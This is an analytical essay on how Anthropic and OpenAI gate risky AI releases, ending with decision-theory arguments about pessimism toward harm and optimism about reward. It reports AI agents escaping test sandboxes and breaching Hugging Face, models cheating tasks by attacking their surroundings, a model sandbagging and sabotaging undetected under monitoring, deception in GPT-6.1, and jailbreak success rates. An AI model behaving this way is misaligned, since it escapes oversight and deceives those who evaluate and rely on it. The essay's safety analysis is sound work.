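Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | Not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | To carry out the company's own plans, and to promote stricter recommendations for the industry |
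| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3, then ASL-4 at the higher threshold | At least ASL-3 protections, extended to more uses at the higher threshold |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one requiring a written case that misalignment risk is acceptable | One threshold, close to the old AI R&D-5; a "strong argument" for safety is an industry recommendation |
| Security against states | At least ASL-4 security at AI R&D-5 | An industry recommendation, with ambitious research projects as the company's plan |
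| Pausing | Pause training of comparable or stronger models until ASL-3 security is in place; withdraw a deployed model if interim measures fail | Delay only under certain conditions concerning competitors |
| Reporting | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports at deployment | A Risk Report every three to six months, including significant internal models |
| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed procedure | The same check, plus a review of the Risk Report's substance in some cases |

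Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding safety goals, and grades its own progress toward them.

Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the new AI research threshold, in two narrow situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

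Suppose Anthropic and two other companies are about to develop highly capable models, and one of the others is careless. The world would have most reason to worry in this situation, but neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay would apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe.

The new policy also changes the effect of doubt. Under version 2.2, doubt about a model's capability triggered safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic is committed to a delay only if it first concludes that a model is highly capable and then has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so doubt on either point leaves it free to continue. One exception is the threshold for sabotage by AI systems, which applies as soon as such sabotage is plausible. But Anthropic's own plan at that threshold is mainly to report on its models, its monitoring and the level of risk.

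Each Risk Report must also explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. This requirement replaces a strict safety limit with a tradeoff between risks and benefits, like the harm penalty in Safe RLHF. The industry recommendations keep the strict limit by requiring a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them unilaterally.

### Anthropic's reasons

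Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Ambiguous tests had made it hard to persuade others that the risks were serious. Governments had moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

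Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but concluded that this would go against the policy's intent. It also argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

This last argument depends on *marginal risk*, the risk that one company adds to the risk that would exist without it. Suppose five companies offer similar models, and an attacker who needs only one of them creates a 2% risk of catastrophe. If one company withdraws, the attacker uses another model and the risk is still 2%. Each company can truthfully claim that it adds almost no risk, yet no company removes the 2%. Version 3.0 partly addresses this problem by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge a high absolute risk even when its own share is small. It also requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an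 external body that oversees parts of the policy, to approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, which gave it a motive not to declare it. This was a weakness of the old rule. Removing the requirement makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest about a model's capabilities, but it also removes the protection the requirement provided.

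### Later revisions and the Risk Reports

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, includes these changes:

- **Pausing.** Since April, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. This is a statement of intent with no trigger.
- **Outside review.** The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review and must approve the choice of reviewers.
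- **Novel biological and chemical weapons.** The threshold used to cover significant help to capable groups. It now asks whether a model can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need.
- **Automated AI research.** A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The alternative trigger is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automation has plausibly caused.

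The second trigger depends on the overall pace of progress. If the baseline is a ninefold gain in effective compute per year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If progress would have slowed to threefold without AI assistance, and AI assistance restores it to ninefold, AI has doubled the pace. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress has not accelerated. The company said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and conceded that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

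In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. This kind of criticism is a gain from the new system, because the old yearly check covered only procedure.

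Anthropic published its next report on August 14, 2026. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also disclosed Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than its strongest released one. It used Model 2 heavily for coding and other work but had no plans to release it. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. OpenAI, by contrast, was delaying its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

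One of Anthropic's newer tests measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic would expect about 85% from a model that could fully replace its research staff. The test again shows some gap between the models and the threshold, but only because the threshold is now the ability to replace the whole research staff. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher.

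Anthropic kept some precautions without proof of danger. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, it acknowledged some uncertainty in its judgement about biological risk and kept the safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

### Was it a broken promise?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, anticipated the anger. He accepted that the old policy easily gave the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise it. The old policy had also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

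He is right about the text. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. But that exception required a specific event, and Anthropic wrote in the introduction to version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which careful companies pause and careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the rule in anticipation of that situation, without relying on the exception.

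Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the details. Anthropic did not lower existing safeguards, and they think it is better for the company to admit its constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't honor. They had already doubted that it would pause. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because reporting high risk will attract less attention than breaking a commitment to pause. They also expect some other companies to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they object that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

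Mowshowitz values the Risk Reports, which he says contain much that Anthropic did not have to disclose, but he objects to the moving thresholds. He now expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous without crossing one. He thinks Anthropic has made good release decisions so far, but argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count. His reason is that an if-then commitment is useful only if it holds when a company is rushing to release a model, which is when the company will find reasons to make an exception.

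Other critics complain that Anthropic made its commitment to pause look more binding than it was, and some have lost trust in its commitments as a result. Williams and Freund, who report these complaints, agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression, though they accept most of its reasons for the change. They think its ability to rebuild trust will depend on whether it follows through on the new policy.

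Williams and Freund use Anthropic's own argument to conclude that if one company can't safely pause alone, it should push harder for rules that bind everyone. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Requiring every such developer to meet the same safety limit would remove much of the competitive case against pausing, though regulators would still have to decide what to do when test results are ambiguous.

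## OpenAI's Astra: a release gate under uncertainty

OpenAI has its own release gate, the Preparedness Framework. The framework's highest danger level "had remained theoretical", as AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) put it, until OpenAI tested Astra in August 2026. Astra was unusually good at breaking into well-defended software. Within four weeks, OpenAI paused some of its work on the model, concluded that Astra had reached the highest level, and released it.

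### High and Critical

OpenAI applied the April 15 version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to Astra. The framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The table gives the rules for cybersecurity.

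| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Without human help, finds and exploits zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
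| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same condition |

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra defences against attack.

OpenAI starts with automated tests that have preset warning scores. If a model exceeds a warning score, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can ask for deeper tests or recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Like Anthropic, OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. But it sets no number for acceptable risk, so deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk requires judgement.

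OpenAI had not specified which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level, as ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Another commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, summed up that level as "do not train further".

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's. This is the marginal-risk argument again, with the other developer's safeguards as a minimum, so it offers little protection if that developer has almost none. OpenAI didn't cite this clause in its August and September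 posts about Astra.

### August: a danger OpenAI couldn't rule out

OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks that summer, according to *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). In one case they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra was not involved.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra. It cited expert opinions and several days of internal tests but gave no scores. SiliconANGLE noted in *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI also didn't specify which of the two Critical criteria Astra might meet.

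OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI was more cautious than the framework required in deciding when to act. The rules for Critical models apply when a model has reached the threshold or OpenAI forecasts that it will, but OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule this out. Its response was less cautious than the framework required, because it halted only the work that fell short of its new controls instead of halting further development.

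OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a broader slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved. The evidence about Astra's hacking ability was still preliminary.

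According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. But OpenAI later explained that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave it time to secure its training systems. The pause is therefore weak evidence that the framework's thresholds work.

The August 18 post also described a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so a job that occupies 1,000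 processors needs about 200 more.

### September: from doubt to a finding

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, along with a detailed safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High.

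| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests.

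Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warned that memory may have inflated this score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days.

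The most direct evidence came from long trials on real targets. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the normal defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

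These results are impressive, but the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, so a strict reader could argue that Astra had not met the threshold. OpenAI took the pessimistic reading of this mixed evidence and decided that it had.

OpenAI was pessimistic about biology too. One test has 60 questions about laboratory skills, with a warning score of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63%), but it refused to answer some of the others properly and may have known the answers. Counting those refusals as correct raised the score to 54 (90%). Partly because of this upper bound, OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology.

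### Why OpenAI released it

Between August 7 and September 3, the evidence that Astra was dangerous became stronger. OpenAI released it because of new evidence about the safeguards, which had to protect against malicious users and unauthorised actions by Astra.

The first safeguard against malicious users is Astra's own training. On a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. The test left out OpenAI's other safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous answers. When OpenAI searched for jailbreaks against the complete system, it found new ones that got Astra to help with attacks, and it added protections against them. Four outside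 companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

OpenAI built a test for unauthorised actions, based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

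On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. This matters because a model can behave well in a test if it recognises the test.

One result weighed against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that testers had instructed most of this behaviour and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. But monitoring was meant to catch whatever alignment training missed. A model that could conceal its intentions might both pass the alignment tests and escape the monitors, so the two safeguards together offer less protection than their separate results suggest.

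### Staged access for defenders

OpenAI applied a much lower standard of proof to Astra's benefits. In its August 7 post, it said it believed such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. The framework did not require OpenAI to show that Astra would prevent more attacks than it enabled.

To pursue this benefit, OpenAI released Astra's abilities in stages. Ordinary users got the model with its strongest cyber functions restricted. OpenAI gave a small group of testers advanced access first and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, a programme for security professionals who verify their identity and protect their accounts.

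The restrictions greatly affect how many cyber requests Astra completes. It completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous, with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised simulated attacks on an organisation's systems, the completion rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of advanced cyber tasks beyond the programme's intended scope.

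Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to widen access. According to Fortune (2026), it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. By November 5, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed an announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work.

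Staged access resembles SafeOpt, which starts with a few safe settings and gradually expands the set. But SafeOpt measures the quantity it has to limit. Trials with vetted defenders show how useful Astra is and how often its safeguards obstruct their work. They show much less about what attackers could do with it, because the vetting is supposed to keep attackers out.

### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, who oversees safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

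Alignment was one of the safeguards that justified releasing GPT-6 Astra. An important part of that justification would not apply to a successor that had similar hacking abilities but deceived its users or exceeded its authority.

The next day, Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected responses from researchers. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. He wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests.

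GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). The change between the stop and this release is harder to assess than the change between August and September. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had published comparisons with the previous model and described the new safeguards. The initial reports on GPT-6.1 named its faults but gave no scores to compare with GPT-6.2's. OpenAI did say in *Managing frontier AI risk*, also in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

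### Did the gate work?

The favourable reading is that OpenAI stopped when it was in doubt, even though stopping was expensive. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote, "Proud that we are erring on the side of caution." OpenAI delayed its largest training run, accepted the permanent overhead of monitoring and restricted a product that customers wanted. It then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, which suggests that the alignment tests were more than a formality.

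The critical reading begins with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time of the break-in and concluded that they would have prevented it, but OpenAI had not applied them to its own experiments.

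OpenAI also had time to prepare. It reported in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that its models' scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November 2025. It was already planning as though each new model could reach the High level. If it had soon begun to assume the same about the Critical level, the stricter controls could have been in place before it trained Astra. Instead, it imposed them after tests showed that it might already have a Critical model.

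A third objection is that OpenAI, which wanted to sell Astra, decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. Its own Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and its leadership approved it. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. On September 1 it was still linking to the framework it had announced in April 2025, whose Critical level was unfinished, although it had expected to update that framework before reaching this point. It described Astra's safeguards at length and judged them sufficient, but it didn't first publish a general Critical standard that outsiders could check them against.

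The favourable reading fits the release decisions fairly well, but during development the gate came late, and OpenAI interpreted the instruction to halt so narrowly that much of the work could continue. On November 16, OpenAI announced further outside scrutiny in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Assessors can expose a weak safety case, but that does not in itself give them the power to block a release.

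### Gates outside the company

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary and helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers who sign it to define levels of risk in advance and to continue with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. In that decision, they must include a *safety margin* that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that attackers might get around.

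Suppose a company decides that a model becomes unacceptable if it can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. The model completes 40%, but earlier tests have underestimated such models by up to 15 percentage points. With a margin of 15 points, the company must treat the score as 55%, so the model fails. This is the rule c⁺(x) ≤ τ with an estimated margin. The code doesn't fix the size of the margin, so the developer must choose and justify it.

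In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could in principle satisfy one and fail the other.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, argues that a licensing system exists in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available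 again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The August delay of Astra was apparently OpenAI's own choice. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Developers therefore can't know in advance which test results would make the government object, and outsiders can't check whether the government applies the same limit to every company.

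## When the asymmetry is coherent

OpenAI asked for much stronger evidence of Astra's safety than of its benefits, and SafeOpt, OptPess-LP and SOOPER apply a similar double standard by design. The obvious objection to all of them is that an agent shouldn't believe the best about reward and the worst about harm on the same evidence.

The charge of incoherence is strongest when the same unknown affects both the goal and the safety limit. Suppose a clinic buys a drug from a new supplier and doesn't know whether the batch is pure. A pure batch has a benefit of 9 and a toxicity of 5, and a contaminated one has a benefit of 3 and a toxicity of 9. If the clinic is optimistic about benefit and pessimistic about toxicity, it will use 9 for both. No batch has both values, so the clinic would be wrong if it believed they described the drug it bought.

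### Bounds and beliefs

The usual answer is that bounds guide choices and are not beliefs. The clinic believes the batch is either pure or contaminated, and may assign a probability to each. It needs one number to decide whether the drug could be good enough to try, and another to decide whether it could be too toxic. Similarly, a traveller who allows two hours for a drive that usually takes one doesn't expect it to take two.

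That answer could be used to excuse almost any prejudice, so it needs a test. If both bounds come from one belief, they should follow from a single set of probabilities, once we account for how bad each kind of mistake would be and what the agent can learn from a trial. They should also change when those consequences change while the evidence stays the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows how this can work. Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, which partly relieves it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other kills, but she can't tell which is which. Jill should prescribe A, even though she is certain it isn't the best drug. If partial relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, then A is worth 90, while B and C are each worth 0 on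 average.

If only the stakes changed, so that the worse of B and C gave slightly less relief than A, worth 85, B would be worth 92.5 on average and Jill should try it. Her probabilities are the same in both cases, though an observer who saw only her choices might call her a pessimist in the first and an optimist in the second.

### Pessimism from unequal stakes

Suppose a planner has to use a single figure for an uncertain cost, and each unit of underestimate does 19 times as much damage as a unit of overestimate. Let F be the probability that the true cost is no higher than the planner's figure. Raising the figure by one small unit adds 1 unit of damage with probability F, because the figure was already high enough. With probability 1 − F it was too low, and the increase saves 19. Raising it is therefore worthwhile as long as

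19 × (1 − F) > F,

which stops being true at F = 19/20. The best figure is the 95th percentile of the cost. If underestimates are k times as bad as overestimates, the best figure is the one at which F = k/(k + 1).

Suppose three planners have the same beliefs about an option's cost, which they represent as a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1. The first planner should use 8.0 if it treats both errors as equally bad, the second should use 9.6 if it treats underestimates as 19 times as bad as overestimates, and the third should use 10.3 if it treats them as 99 times as bad. With a limit of 10, the third planner refuses the option and the other two accept it.

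The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no decision. If breaking the limit is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing a safe option, the agent should accept an option only when the probability of a break is below 5%. This gives the rule c⁺(x) ≤ τ, with the 95th percentile of the option's cost as the upper bound. By the same logic, the margin of two standard deviations in the drone experiments implies a ratio of about 43 to 1. That seems low if one error crashes the drone and the other only wastes a good controller.

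The ratio in this derivation depends on what the agent loses by refusing. If the option's benefit were ten times as large, the ratio would fall from 19 to 1.9, and the agent should use the 66th percentile. Unequal stakes therefore justify pessimism about harm but not, by themselves, a limit that holds however large the gain.

### Optimism from the value of information

An agent chooses twice between two options. One is known to give a reward of 0.5 each time. The other gives 1 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Its expected reward on the first try is also 0.5.

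If the agent tries the unknown option first, it succeeds half the time. A success makes high rates more probable and raises the expected rate to 2/3, so the agent tries it again. A failure lowers the expected rate to 1/3, so the agent switches to the known option. The expected total is

0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.5 ≈ 1.083.

Starting with the known option yields 1.0, because anything learned on the second try comes too late to use. With only one try, both options are worth 0.5, so neither has an advantage.

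The advantage can be expressed as a bonus added to the unknown option's estimated value of 0.5. With two tries, the known option would have to be worth 0.556 for the agent to be indifferent between them, so the bonus is 0.056. With three tries, it would have to be worth 0.591, so the bonus is 0.091. The agent acts as if the unknown option were better than it estimates, and more so when it has more tries in which to use what it learns. This is the optimism of the upper confidence bound, derived here without giving the agent any optimistic beliefs.

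Small changes to the example remove the advantage. If the agent never sees the result of the first try, the expected total is 1.0 whatever it does. If a failure ends the run, starting with the unknown option yields only 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 ≈ 0.83. A misleading signal can be worse than none. Suppose the known option yields 0.55 and a faulty sensor reports every try of the unknown option as a success. The agent tries the unknown option, sees a success and tries it again, for an average total of 1.0, whereas choosing the known option twice would have yielded 1.1.

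### Four premises

Together, the two derivations support the asymmetry if four things are true.

1. Nobody can undo the harm of a broken limit.
2. A disappointing reward costs little, and the agent can try something else.
3. The agent soon finds out how well it has done on the real objective.
4. Every serious harm counts towards the limit.

The first premise matters because information about losses is valuable too. Suppose a fallback policy earns 10 per round, and an untried option has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it earns 11. A single trial shows whether it is safe. If an unsafe option causes a one-time loss of 500, after which the agent can return to the fallback, the expected loss is 50 and the expected gain is 0.9 per round, so the trial is worthwhile in any run of 56 rounds or more. If an unsafe option destroys the machine, however, the agent loses the fallback's 10 in every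 remaining round. The expected loss is then 1 per round, which exceeds the expected gain of 0.9 however long the run lasts.

A long future is therefore a reason to explore actions that may cause harm the agent can recover from, but not harm it can't. This is also why optimism about cost makes sense in a simulator, where ORAC used it, and why agents that must try everything fail in environments with traps.

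The fourth premise ensures that the agent's optimism does not extend to harmful options. If the safety limit omits some harm, the agent treats options that cause that harm like any others, and may favour them because they are unfamiliar.

| Case | Harm can't be undone | Disappointment costs little | Feedback on the real objective | Limit covers serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on a drone | Yes, if it crashes | Yes, one short trial | Yes, a measured score | Only after researchers limited rotation |
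| OptPess-LP, streaming task | No | Yes, one episode | Yes | Yes, if only average use matters |
| SOOPER on a race car | Partly | Yes, one episode | Yes | On average, not in every run |
| Reward models | No separate limit | Only if new labels correct the error | No, a proxy | No, harm is part of the score |
| Language models with a harm limit | Yes, once a user acts on a reply | Mostly | No, a proxy | As far as the cost model recognises harm |
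| Bayesian guardrails | Yes | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent | As far as a credible theory predicts it |
| Release gates at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, for the worst harms | Mostly | Partial and late | Only the dangers on the company's list |

The drone with a rotation limit comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The streaming task fails the first, since a base station that exceeds its budget in one episode can use less in the next. Its designers may still want zero violations, for example because of a contract, but they can't justify that by irreversibility.

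Reward models trained on fixed data fail the third premise, as over-optimisation shows, so the argument for optimism doesn't apply to them.

Release gates satisfy the first premise better than the third. A company quickly learns how many customers use a new model and how much they pay. It takes much longer to learn whether the model has helped defenders more than attackers, and the answer may never be clear. The case for pessimism about catastrophic harm is therefore strong, but optimism about social benefit can't rely on quick correction. That optimism is better supported when companies release a model in stages and measure what each group of users achieves with it.

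### Is the limit only a label?

A designer can rewrite a limit as a penalty within the objective. For the three options from the start, with a cost limit of 10, the designer could subtract 100 from the reward whenever the cost exceeds the limit. Option C, whose reward and cost both range from 6 to 12, would then score between −94 and 12. Option B would score between 3 and 9, and option A between 4 and 6. An agent that is optimistic about its objective would now choose C, which it refused when the harm was a separate limit. The options are the same in both cases, so the agent's attitude toward uncertain harm seems to depend only on whether the designer writes the harm as a limit or a penalty.

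Philosophers treat absolute moral rules in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to express a ban on killing innocent people as a value to maximise. The first ranks options by whether they break the rule and uses other benefits only to settle ties. Under uncertainty this becomes fanatical, because no benefit could justify raising the risk of a violation from one in a billion to two in a billion. The second gives violations a finite penalty but caps the benefits. If saving lives can be worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000, no number of lives saved justifies a certain killing, but enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%.

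One reply to the objection is that a risk threshold and a penalty lead to different choices. If a violation carries a penalty of 100, a reward of 120 justifies an act that is certain to cause one, whereas a threshold rules out that act whatever the reward. The two agree reliably only if the penalty is larger than any possible reward, which requires a cap on rewards. A threshold also differs from the fanatical ranking, because below it the agent may accept more risk for more reward.

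The other reply is that some mistakes are irreversible, and moving a term from one part of a formula to another doesn't change that. In the example with the fallback policy, the machine is lost for good whichever way the formula is written.

These replies work, but they concede part of the objection. The case for optimism depends on whether a mistake will come to light and whether the agent can correct it, not on whether something is called an objective. The original SafeOpt, for example, is both optimistic and pessimistic about the same function. A designer who puts an irreversible harm into the objective, as happens when one reward score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, applies optimism where pessimism is needed.

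The right amount of pessimism still falls as the benefit rises, which is a problem for a fixed limit. But a fixed limit is defensible in practice because an optimistic agent judges benefits poorly. If it overrates a benefit tenfold and uses that estimate to set its caution, it will accept a 34% chance of breaking the limit when it should accept only 5%. Keeping the limit fixed stops optimism about the objective from weakening the safety test. A company that hopes to profit from a model has a similar reason not to let its own forecast of the benefits decide how much risk is acceptable. The drawback is that a fixed limit will sometimes block an option whose benefits do outweigh the risk.

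### Rules for choosing without probabilities

All these calculations use probabilities, which a company assessing a new kind of model may not have. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for such cases. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, it looks only at the best and worst outcomes of each option:

score = α × best case + (1 − α) × worst case.

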